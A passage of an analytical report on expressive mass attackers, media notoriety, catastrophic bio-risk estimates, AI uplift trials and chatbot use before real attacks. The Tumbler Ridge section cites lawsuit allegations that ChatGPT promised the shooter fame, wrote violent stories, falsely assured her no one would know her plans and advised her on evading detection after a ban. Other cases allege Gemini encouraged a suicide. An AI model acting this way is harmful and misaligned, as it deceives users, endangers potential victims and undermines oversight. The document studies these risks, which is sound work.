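Fame-seeking attackers tend to be young. In a 2016 study that Langman quotes, Lankford found that they averaged 20.4 years old, compared with 34.5 for other attackers. In *The globalization of American mass shootings?*, Silva and Lankford (2024) found many similarities between fame-seekers in the United States and those elsewhere. Fame-seekers were a small minority in the Secret Service's study, though attackers don't always reveal this motive.

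Fame-seekers may be dangerous out of proportion to their numbers, because someone who expects a higher death toll to bring more attention has a reason to kill more people. Public mass shootings have become deadlier. In the data Diouane and Silver used, the average number of deaths rose from 6.1 before 2000 to 7.9 afterwards. In *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?*, Lankford and Silver (2020) look for the explanation in attackers' changing motives and methods. Fame-seeking could account for part of the rise, but the average alone isn't enough to distinguish its effect from that of changes in weapons or planning.

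In the deterrence formula, notoriety (N) is part of what the attacker hopes to gain. The man who expects to die has a 0.8 chance of success and an expected cost of 1.5. If notoriety makes up 9 of the 10 units of benefit, removing it cuts his expected benefit from 8 to 0.8, and he gives up. If it makes up only 1 unit, his expected benefit is still 7.2, and he attacks. Denying attackers publicity could therefore deter some people whom prison can't, but it would do almost nothing to stop a man who mainly wants revenge on his colleagues.

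### Withholding names and images

This reasoning is behind proposals to change how journalists report on attacks. In 2018 Lankford and Eric Madfis summed up theirs as "Don't name them, don't show them, but report everything else". A campaign called No Notoriety makes similar requests. Route Fifty's *Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (2017) suggests that readers would probably not accept complete anonymity, because they want to know who the attackers were and why they did it. It also mentions Mother Jones's milder proposal to use the name as little as possible and avoid photographs that make the attacker look impressive.

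The most relevant evidence is a natural experiment in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022), which tested whether coverage of shootings causes more shootings. This is hard to test because shootings also cause coverage, so the study used natural disasters, which take up time on the evening news for unrelated reasons. When disasters crowded out reports of shootings on ABC's main news programme, fewer shootings seemed to follow. More coverage predicted more shootings for up to a month.

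This conflicts with Fox's finding that coverage had no such effect. Walker told The Trace that it was not surprising the two teams got different results, because they used different samples and methods. Even if Jetter and Walker are right, they studied the amount of coverage, while the guidelines mainly concern names and faces. They also found more shootings after the anniversaries of the deadliest past attacks, and concluded that the evidence favoured behavioural contagion. If people are responding to reminders of the act itself, a long report that leaves out the killer's name might do as much harm as one that includes it.

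Suicides are common enough for researchers to detect changes within weeks. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* estimated that after a celebrity's suicide in 2014, the influence of such deaths on people already considering suicide roughly tripled. Mass shootings, at only a few dozen a year, are too rare for anyone to measure a comparable change as precisely. A test of the guidelines would also need some places where editors followed them and others where they didn't, but coverage of these attacks is national.

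The guidelines are probably still worth following, because an attacker's name adds little to most people's understanding of an attack. They probably have little effect on committed fans, whose communities collect everything about a killer and will find his name anyway.

### What an assistant could add

A chatbot gives people another way to study past attackers. The table compares what attackers in Langman's cases did without AI to what a chatbot might add.

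| Use | What attackers have done without AI | What an assistant might add |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing past attacks | Compiled a spreadsheet on 500 killers | Quick answers and endless follow-up questions |
| Comparing death tolls | Compared the tolls of two role models | A ranking that reads like a list of scores |
| Role-play | Said they were carrying out earlier killers' will | A supposed killer who answers |
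| Writing a manifesto | Borrowed sentences from the Columbine killers | A more fluent text that might impress more readers |

The possible additions are mostly fears so far. Varga describes five attacks and attempted attacks from 2025 and 2026. In four of them, people used chatbots mainly to get information for planning. Lawsuits over the fifth, the Tumbler Ridge shooting, allege that the chatbot became a confidant. Varga doesn't report that a chatbot helped any of these people imitate an earlier killer. The fandom does make AI-generated videos, but making or watching one is very different from planning an attack.

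Reconstructions and death tolls of past attacks would probably not help an attacker much. Books and news archives already contain the facts, and the man who catalogued 500 killers did so without AI. OpenAI limits some of ChatGPT's answers about past attacks, but strict limits on discussing history would mostly affect harmless people. At least five school shooters wrote essays about school shootings for their classes, but so have many students who never hurt anyone. A chatbot can reasonably explain what happened in an attack and decline to rank killers by number of victims.

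Role-play could influence an attacker more than a book does, because a chatbot can reply. One attacker in 2014 said he heard the Columbine and Virginia Tech killers talking to him. A chatbot that spoke as one of them could approve a similar person's plan at any hour, and he might find it more persuasive than his own imagination. No experiment has established this, and none could ethically test it on people at risk. But a company could forbid its chatbot to play real mass killers with little loss to users, since few people other than novelists and trainers have a good reason to ask.

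Refusing to help an attacker write a manifesto does little to hinder him, because he can write a bad one himself and still expect the news to report it. But to get useful help he may have to explain what he intends to do, which would give the AI company a warning it would not otherwise have had.

An assistant might also make past killers less appealing. Someone who sees the Columbine killers as avengers of the bullied may be relying on early news reports, and an assistant could accurately explain that the killers attacked the whole school. This might persuade someone who is only beginning to believe the story, though perhaps not someone who needs it to be true.

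## Whether expressive attackers could cause a catastrophe

A typical public mass shooting kills fewer than ten people. A contagious disease could kill millions, so even a tiny chance that an expressive attacker might release one could matter more than all the shootings together. The argument that he might has four steps:

1. Some people would kill indiscriminately, on almost any scale, if they could.
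2. Very few of them can.
3. The main obstacle for the rest is that mass-casualty weapons demand skill, patience and materials.
4. AI may supply part of the skill and shorten the work, so more of them could succeed.

### Who would want mass death

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) complained that researchers on human extinction had studied the weapons and mostly neglected the people who might use them. In Torres's thought experiment, a world where everyone is peaceful and almost everyone has a weapon that could end civilisation is less dangerous than a world with only one such weapon that a quarter of the population, all psychopaths, can access.

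Most terrorists would not destroy humanity even if they could, Torres argues, because their goals depend on its survival. The Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by ending civilisation. Torres lists four kinds of people who might do it:

- apocalyptic terrorists, who believe that destroying the world will save it
- future ecoterrorists who think the biosphere can survive only if humans die out
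- negative utilitarians, who think morality consists in minimising suffering, which on some versions means that a world without people would be better
- "idiosyncratic agents", such as school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before they die

Apocalyptic terrorists, ecoterrorists and negative utilitarians would all be strategic attackers, however strange their goals. Only the idiosyncratic agents are expressive. Torres (2023) later gave historical examples of each type in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, and also raised the researcher Luke Kemp's question of who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe happened. The people most responsible might not have wanted a catastrophe.

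In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts all such people into one group, the "apocalyptic residual", who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Their motives include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to this group and that no threat of punishment would deter them. He concludes that if mass destruction ever became easy, governments could prevent it only by watching everyone closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing it. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such surveillance, which he considers already well known.

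Nobody has counted the residual. Bostrom infers that it exists from the variety of human character, since among billions of people there will be somebody willing to do almost any given thing. This is a convincing reason to think the number is above zero, but it does little to show whether it is closer to eighty people or 80,000.

Most known expressive attackers probably don't belong to the residual. Mass shooters usually know at least some of their victims, and a pandemic would not help a man who wants revenge on his former colleagues. Someone who wants fame needs people to survive and remember him, though an attack that killed a million people would still leave enough survivors for that. The online groups that admire killing for its own sake come closest to Torres's description. But a teenager in one of these groups who says he would kill everyone has not shown that he would spend two years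 working towards it.

### Skill as a screen

A mass-casualty attack requires somebody who is both willing and able. Suppose one person in a million is willing and one in 10,000 has the skill, and that the two traits are unrelated. In a population of eight billion, the number of people with both is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.8

So there would probably be about one such person alive, or none. If AI gave the skill to one person in 1,000, there would be eight. The number of willing people would be the same, but ten times as many of them could act. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might worry about helping novices even if it thinks hardly any of them are dangerous.

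Skill and willingness to attack may well be related. Years of scientific training usually require some stability and give people supervisors, colleagues and a career to lose, which should make them less likely to attack. But a group can recruit scientists and then persuade them to kill. A person can also acquire a dangerous skill for ordinary reasons and later become willing to misuse it.

### Three attacks

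Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader predicted the end of the world, had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and plenty of money for its sarin programme, far more than a lone attacker could hope for. Bostrom notes that it also sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. It tried several times to attack people with biological agents but is not known to have killed anyone that way. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 injured thousands of people and killed 14, including one who died in 2020. One man also killed 14 people by driving into a crowd in New Orleans.

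The cult's motives were mixed. Its beliefs were apocalyptic, but it attacked the subway partly for a strategic reason, to disrupt a police raid that it expected. The case is the best evidence that attackers with money, willingness and scientific training can still fail to cause a catastrophe, but it is more than thirty years old. The cult's scientists had to find their own mistakes. A modern AI system might have pointed some of them out, though nobody can say whether that would have been enough to make the attack catastrophic.

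In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI first focused on a scientist who turned out not to be involved, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then suspected a microbiologist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

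Some of his colleagues never accepted this, and no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. A separate panel reviewed his psychiatric records and thought the case against him was persuasive. It also judged that he would have lost his security clearance if the army had known about his history.

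If the Justice Department was right, the attacker got both his skill and the material through his job. His motive is harder to establish. Investigators suggested that he feared for the future of his vaccine programme, which would make him largely strategic, but they also described personal resentments. Some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin, which someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would be unlikely to write. If the Justice Department was wrong, the case shows almost nothing about motive, although whoever prepared the letters probably had expert skill or help from someone who did.

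The Germanwings crash is the clearest case of an expressive or suicidal person killing on a large scale without a conventional weapon. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. French investigators thought he was probably suffering from psychotic depression. Doctors had declared him unfit to work, but he hid this from his employer. A former girlfriend told a German newspaper he had said that one day everyone would know his name. If her uncorroborated account is true, he may also have wanted notoriety.

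The co-pilot did not need to learn anything new, because an airline had already trained him and trusted him with an aircraft. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep out hijackers in the cabin, and the door kept the captain out too.

An AI system that refused every dangerous question would not have prevented this crash, and probably would not have prevented the anthrax letters if the army microbiologist sent them. Employers are better placed to stop such people. Bostrom suggests stricter screening of applicants to certain laboratories in the first years of a dangerous technology, when only specialists can use it. The panel's finding about the microbiologist's clearance supports this, but the co-pilot's case shows that screening has limits. His airline knew he had been depressed during training and let him continue after he recovered, which would be reasonable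 for most people with his history.

### What the uplift trials measured

The best evidence on whether AI weakens the screen comes from trials comparing novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, were about four times as accurate as those with internet search alone.

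That figure is an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. They did beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, but the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

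One exception was a set of problems for which Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper. The two groups scored about the same on these. This suggests that AI helped in the other tasks partly by finding the right information, which would matter less to someone who already had it.

The participants did all of this work on a computer. They did not have to obtain materials, handle anything living or hide what they were doing. The trial also could not measure whether a person who wanted to kill would have persisted.

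*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The 153 participants had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus. All of them had the internet, and 77 also had the leading models of summer 2025 with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

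So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

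Forecasters had expected the AI group to do much better. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most.

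The result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task that began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing that step, 12 of whom (21%) went on to succeed in the laboratory. According to the notebooks, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual part could be as high as 41%. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, including mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make. The people with workable plans may have been more able to begin with, so 41% probably overstates what the rest would have achieved with better advice.

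Scientists also disagree about how much of a barrier manual skill is. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, to describe very different abilities. They think a novice can learn basic techniques in days or weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, and that a dangerous project may need only the basic techniques. But only about one in seventeen novices in the trial finished the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory and all the materials provided, which suggests that combining basic techniques is harder than learning each one.

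The two trials are consistent with other research on scientists' use of AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. However, it cites earlier demonstrations in which AI systems planned and ran physical experiments themselves. If such automation became widely available, a novice's lack of manual skill would no longer protect people from an attack.

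### Why most would still choose something simpler

Even if AI removed the need for expertise, most expressive attackers would probably keep using their current methods. They learn from earlier attackers, who mostly used guns, knives and vehicles. An attacker who identifies with a particular killer may want to copy that killer's attack, including the weapon. A gun also lets him choose his victims and see the result.

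But unfamiliar methods can become familiar. Bostrom expects that after one spectacular attack with a new weapon, everyone would know such an attack was possible and more people would think of trying it. Even if the first person to use a method is very unusual, the people who copy him may not be.

Many attackers also seem poorly suited to long projects. Most mass shooters are in a crisis before they attack, and someone in that state is unlikely to complete a year of careful work. Even in the laboratory trial, where people volunteered and received hourly pay, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. But some attackers persist, as the boy in Pirkkala did, and an AI assistant might help others keep going by breaking the work into small steps.

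A long project also gives other people more time to notice it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody discovers the plan and stops it. The chance of escaping discovery for 24 months is then 0.95^24, or about 29%. If AI halved the time to 12 months, the chance would rise to 54%. The attacker's final skill might be the same with or without AI, so a trial that measured only skill would miss this part of the uplift.

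An attacker would also need materials, which a chatbot can't supply. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from, but a real attacker would have to find both without arousing suspicion. The trial therefore shows how novices perform after someone else has solved some of the hardest problems for them.

Bostrom imagines a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If it were a small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive, because few groups would manage to make one. If it were a disease that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. The counterarguments are good reasons to expect that a typical expressive attacker won't cause a catastrophe, but they are weaker if one atypical attacker is enough to cause it.

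### How much the guess matters

The invented risk sum for AI developers counted 250 expected deaths a year from expressive individuals and 4,000 from strategic groups. Suppose that each of the 100 yearly attempts by expressive individuals also had a one in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. That adds

100 × 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths

The expressive attackers' share of all expected deaths rises from 6% to 24%. Other guesses give very different answers.

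| Chance that an attempt kills a million | Expected deaths added per year | Expressive attackers' share of all expected deaths | Average time between such attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 96% | 10 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 72% | 100 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 24% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 8% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 | 6% | 100,000 years |

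Expressive and strategic attackers cause equal expected deaths if the chance of an expressive attacker causing a catastrophe is about one in 27,000. Above that, a company that planned only for strategic groups would miss most of the danger. Below one in a million, the company could ignore the possibility of a catastrophe caused by an expressive attacker and miss very little of the danger.

The historical record rules out only the highest guess, a one in 1,000 chance that an attempt kills a million people. Assuming 100 attempts a year for the past 60 years, there have been 6,000 attempts, and none killed that many. If the chance per attempt were one in 1,000, the probability of this would be about one in 400. If it were one in 10,000, the probability would be 55%, so we can't use the record to choose between that guess and the lower ones. Nearly all of those years also came before anyone had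 access to a capable chatbot.

Expert forecasts don't settle the question either. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or through any kind of attack, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, which fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial. In the invented calculation, the yearly chance of killing a million people was 0.1% for expressive attackers alone and 0.4% for strategic groups, so both guesses look high by comparison. But the middle half of the forecasters' original answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

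The uncertainty about how much AI helps is smaller than this, at least for the models in the trial. If AI multiplied the chance of a catastrophe by 1.42, the 1,000 expected deaths would become 1,420. At 2.62, the top of the plausible range, they would become 2,620. But a real project has many stages, and a small advantage at each could multiply into a large one. Newer models may also help more. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they raised their median estimate of an outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.7%, evidently because they thought other obstacles would remain.

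The guess also affects which remedies are worth trying. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from an easy weapon of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even roughly, how many people would have to use the weapon to devastate civilisation. Suppose 1,000 people are willing and able, and the number required is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Reducing the 1,000 people to 500 helps only if the number required is above 500. If the probability within each range is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is log 2 ÷ log 1,000, or about 10%.

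In the invented calculation, halving the attempts would halve the expected deaths, because each attempt is so unlikely to succeed that two successes in a year almost never happen. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes reducing the residual through deradicalisation. By the same calculation, deradicalisation would save the most lives while mass-casualty weapons are still hard to make, and far fewer once they become easy to make.

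## What chatbots did in known attacks

So far, attackers known to have used chatbots beforehand have chosen guns, knives and explosives rather than mass-casualty weapons. The deadliest of these attacks killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It is also the best documented, because survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI and quote the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT in court filings.

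### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old woman killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to a nearby secondary school, where she killed five children and an educational assistant, and then killed herself. She also wounded 27 people, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

There had been warning signs for years. Mother Jones reports that she had a history of suicidal thoughts and had been hospitalized against her will. She had dropped out of school, used drugs, and engaged heavily with violent and extremist material online. In 2023, police went to her home after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point police took guns from the house and later returned them, but she used other guns in the attack.

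Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed part of the company's role in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected the attacker's account. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not report it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which the company's threshold then required. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account and shared it with the police. Its system for catching banned users had missed that account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the first account under its revised criteria.

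The letter doesn't mention any disagreement among the staff. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that some employees thought her descriptions of gun violence showed that she intended to commit it, and that several urged senior leaders to alert the police. OpenAI said it considered doing so, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, a news item on a Maryland state website. The company said it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked more like an attempt to limit the company's own risk.

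In April, OpenAI's chief executive said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, without conceding that ChatGPT had contributed to the attack. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

### What the lawsuits allege

On 29 April 2026, the law firm Edelson filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive in a California federal court, alleging negligence, wrongful death, a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooter (Edelson, 2026). Survivors filed 30 more at the start of September (The New York Times, 2026). British Columbia also sued later that month, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI then tried and failed to keep the conversations out of the public record (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler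 Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). On 8 December, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes the conversations at length.

*'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) reports an exchange from spring 2025, as quoted by one side in a lawsuit. The attacker told ChatGPT that she thought about a "mass casualty attack" and found it satisfying to imagine herself as the perpetrator. ChatGPT allegedly answered that violent thoughts without any intention to act were more common than people realised. That could reassure somebody frightened by her own thoughts, but the attacker replied that she enjoyed them and added, "I sometimes think about actually doing bad things, I just haven't."

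She later said she had access to guns. ChatGPT allegedly replied, "You've bridged fantasy and reality", and called this dangerous. That was accurate, but the conversations continued.

In another exchange, she wrote that she was going to attack a shopping mall and asked what would stop her. ChatGPT allegedly replied, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." When she pointed out that a bot couldn't call anyone, it agreed and added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." This was false, because OpenAI scanned conversations and its staff could read the ones its system flagged. The assurance may have led her to reveal more, which would have helped anyone monitoring the account. But it also played down the chance of a police visit before the attack, which even an attacker who expects to die has reason to fear.

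About six months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the shooter allegedly asked ChatGPT whether people would idolise her afterwards. According to the complaint, as reported by ABC News, ChatGPT wrote a fake news report and a fake Wikipedia entry based on her wish to kill, and told her that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed a certain number of people. It also wrote stories at her request in which she shot people, including a child, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026).

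In the deterrence formula, such replies would raise the notoriety (N) she expected, and linking fame to a number of deaths would give her a reason to kill more people. If the quotations are accurate, she could read her own news coverage in advance and ask for another version, while earlier attackers who wanted fame had to imagine theirs. The quotations also suggest an expressive attacker, since she describes enjoying the idea of violence and asks about her reputation. None of the published excerpts mentions a person or group she blamed, though other parts of the logs may.

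The complaint says that she told ChatGPT on her second account why OpenAI had closed the first, and that ChatGPT advised her how to avoid detection. She allegedly kept discussing mass murder for months and received advice about firearms. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of school shootings, and ChatGPT answered.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI stayed silent to protect itself. They say its investigations team, which included threat assessment specialists, urged the company to report the first account. The attacker had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, so the police would have known where to look. According to the complaint, OpenAI's leaders refused because the police would have seen the chat logs, exposing the company to enormous liability. OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold. Its later behaviour fits either explanation. It contacted the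 police two days after the shooting, when staying silent would have been riskier than speaking, and it continued to resist wider disclosure.

On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing among other things that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the motion, in which OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get, and says the attacker complained about the newer versions after several cautious answers.

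These counts make it hard to believe that ChatGPT simply encouraged her for a year. But they don't show how many of her violent prompts it answered, and a few dozen harmful replies could matter more than 1,800 refusals. She also kept asking after hundreds of refusals, which is unusual whatever the chatbot said to her.

The attacker seems to have confided in a person as well as in ChatGPT. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They say she chatted with the attacker for months, gave her advice, and agreed to livestream the attack and not to call the police. The woman allegedly kept to this agreement even after the attacker admitted, on the day of the attack, to killing her own mother and half-brother.

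### Four other cases

The other well-known cases have much thinner public records. OpenAI makes the chatbot in the first three and Google in the fourth.

| Case | Apparent motive | Suicidal? | What he asked or told the chatbot | Did the company notice beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | Political complaints; relief from memories of war | Yes, killed himself | Questions about explosives and surveillance | No public sign that it did |
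| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | Unclear | Yes, in the months before | Loneliness, suicidal thoughts, questions about school shootings | Found the account afterwards |
| Pirkkala stabbing, May 2025 | Unclear | Not reported | Hundreds of queries about methods and past killings | OpenAI has not commented |
| Gavalas lawsuit, March 2026 | Delusion, according to the lawsuit | Yes, killed himself | Emotional attachment to the chatbot | Not known |

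After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the soldier information "already publicly available on the internet" and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. He had served in the Special Forces, so he probably needed less help than most people would.

The man accused of the Florida State University shooting, which killed two people and injured six, told ChatGPT he worried that he was an "incel", a man who can't find a sexual partner and often blames women for it. "Women just hate me," he wrote, according to chat logs obtained by Mother Jones. He also asked what happens to school shooters in court. He may have been weighing the punishment, which would make him easier to deter than the rest of the logs suggest, or he may only have been curious. He asked how to operate his gun about three minutes before he allegedly started firing, and ChatGPT told him.

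OpenAI says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account that probably belonged to the suspect and gave the information to the police. Florida's attorney general has since investigated the company and announced a subpoena, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. The dates matter for the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits because, when OpenAI's staff reviewed the third account that June, the company already knew of two ChatGPT users linked to public attacks.

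In Pirkkala, the boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report on court documents, says he used ChatGPT for nearly four months, while Varga says six. Both describe him using it as a planning aid, to research attack methods and mass killings. Neither says whether he told ChatGPT about a grievance.

The Gavalas lawsuit, which concerns an attack that didn't happen, alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, exploited a Florida man's emotional attachment to it and sent him on imaginary missions. On one of them, according to the suit, he went armed to a place near Miami's airport and was on the brink of a "mass casualty attack". Gemini then allegedly encouraged his suicide and set a countdown clock for it. Google replied that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are not perfect.

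### Information, validation and company

A chatbot could contribute to an attack by giving the attacker information, by validating his grievance or by keeping him company while he plans.

Chatbots gave attackers information in almost every case. Varga also mentions a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and a sixteen-year-old who tried to stab police officers in Tira, Israel. Both had asked chatbots about methods. Information is the easiest kind of help to find in a chat log. It is also often the easiest kind for an attacker to get elsewhere, as OpenAI pointed out after the Las Vegas attack. But a chatbot is faster than a search engine and can answer follow-up questions. The Florida suspect might have found the same answer online within a minute, or he might have struggled to find it and lost his nerve.

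The clearest case of validation is from Connecticut, where a man killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025. He believed that she had tried to poison him, and ChatGPT allegedly agreed that this was a "betrayal". Mother Jones reports from court records that a Pittsburgh man who admitted stalking and threatening 11 women had treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend", and used it to defend his way of thinking. The alleged replies in Tumbler Ridge instead presented the fantasy of violence as acceptable and promised fame for carrying it out, which could encourage even someone who has no grievance.

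The evidence that chatbots kept attackers company consists mostly of allegations. One Tumbler Ridge complaint calls ChatGPT a "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally" and alleges that it used its memory feature to build a detailed profile of the attacker. A chatbot that remembers the plan and will always discuss it might keep a person interested in it for months when he would otherwise have moved on. But the conversations could also make him less likely to act, if they give him the attention he wanted from the attack. The cases can't show how often that happens.

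In the deterrence formula, information raises the chance of success (q), and validation raises the value of the act to the attacker (V). Company may keep V high for longer and make the effort (C) feel smaller. The Gavalas lawsuit also alleges that the chatbot supplied the mission itself. If a court accepts that, the case would be the strongest example of a chatbot creating a danger that had not existed before.

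### What threat assessors have seen

Some threat assessors think information and validation work together. Ringrose, the Vancouver practitioner who spoke of "facilitated fixation", told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now produce in minutes a plan they could not have put together themselves. So they get approval for their preoccupation and a way to act on it from the same source, often in the same conversation.

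Another expert, with psychiatric training, described about half a dozen recent cases, most involving possible violence at work. He said the people were insecure and that technical answers gave them "a feeling of power, of getting away with something". An answer that anyone could find in a library adds nothing to a person's ability to attack, but it might make them feel capable of it and more willing to try. A trial that measured uplift only by whether novices completed a task would not detect this effect.

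The same expert thought that chatbots prolong conversations by collecting details about a user and reflecting them back, which makes them good at "the care and feeding of a delusion". A third practitioner said that people often get around account bans and continue. In one recent case, after being banned, a user produced threats with a chatbot and sent them to his targets from at least ten email addresses.

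A threat assessor interviewed by Mother Jones for a later article stressed that young mass shooters are often deeply ambivalent about killing and dying. He thought someone should ask such a person what is wrong, show concern and urge him to tell an adult. A chatbot that helps with the plan and ignores his doubts misses that opportunity. The FBI and Secret Service studies showed that friends and relatives miss it too. A chatbot's failure to help therefore doesn't necessarily leave him worse off, but it does if he would otherwise have talked to someone who responded well.

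These practitioners have seen evidence that researchers haven't, so their judgement deserves some weight. But most of them spoke anonymously about confidential cases, so nobody else can check what they saw. In the half-dozen workplace cases, investigators found the chatbot conversations only after opening a case for some other reason. The cases are therefore useful for learning how dangerous people use chatbots, but much less useful for judging whether chatbots made them dangerous.

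### Five proposed mechanisms

Varga goes further than the practitioners and proposes five ways ordinary conversations with a chatbot might radicalise someone, even if no extremist is involved. Some of these hypotheses start from documented properties of AI systems, while others extend theories about human influence to chatbots.

| Mechanism | What Varga proposes | How it fits the known cases |
|---|---|---|
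| Sycophantic validation | Training makes chatbots agreeable, so they endorse grievances that friends would question | Fits the Connecticut allegations; ChatGPT also refused many of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's prompts |
| Parasocial bonding | The user grows attached to the chatbot and trusts it like a person | Fits the Windsor Castle case and the Gavalas allegations |
| Incremental normalisation | Each extreme statement that goes unchallenged makes the next one seem ordinary | Complete, dated chat logs could test it |
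| Invisibility | Nobody else sees the conversation, so nobody intervenes | OpenAI's staff saw some of the Tumbler Ridge conversations |
| Perceived autonomy of beliefs | The user takes ideas that the chatbot reflects back for his own conclusions | None of the cases offers clear evidence |

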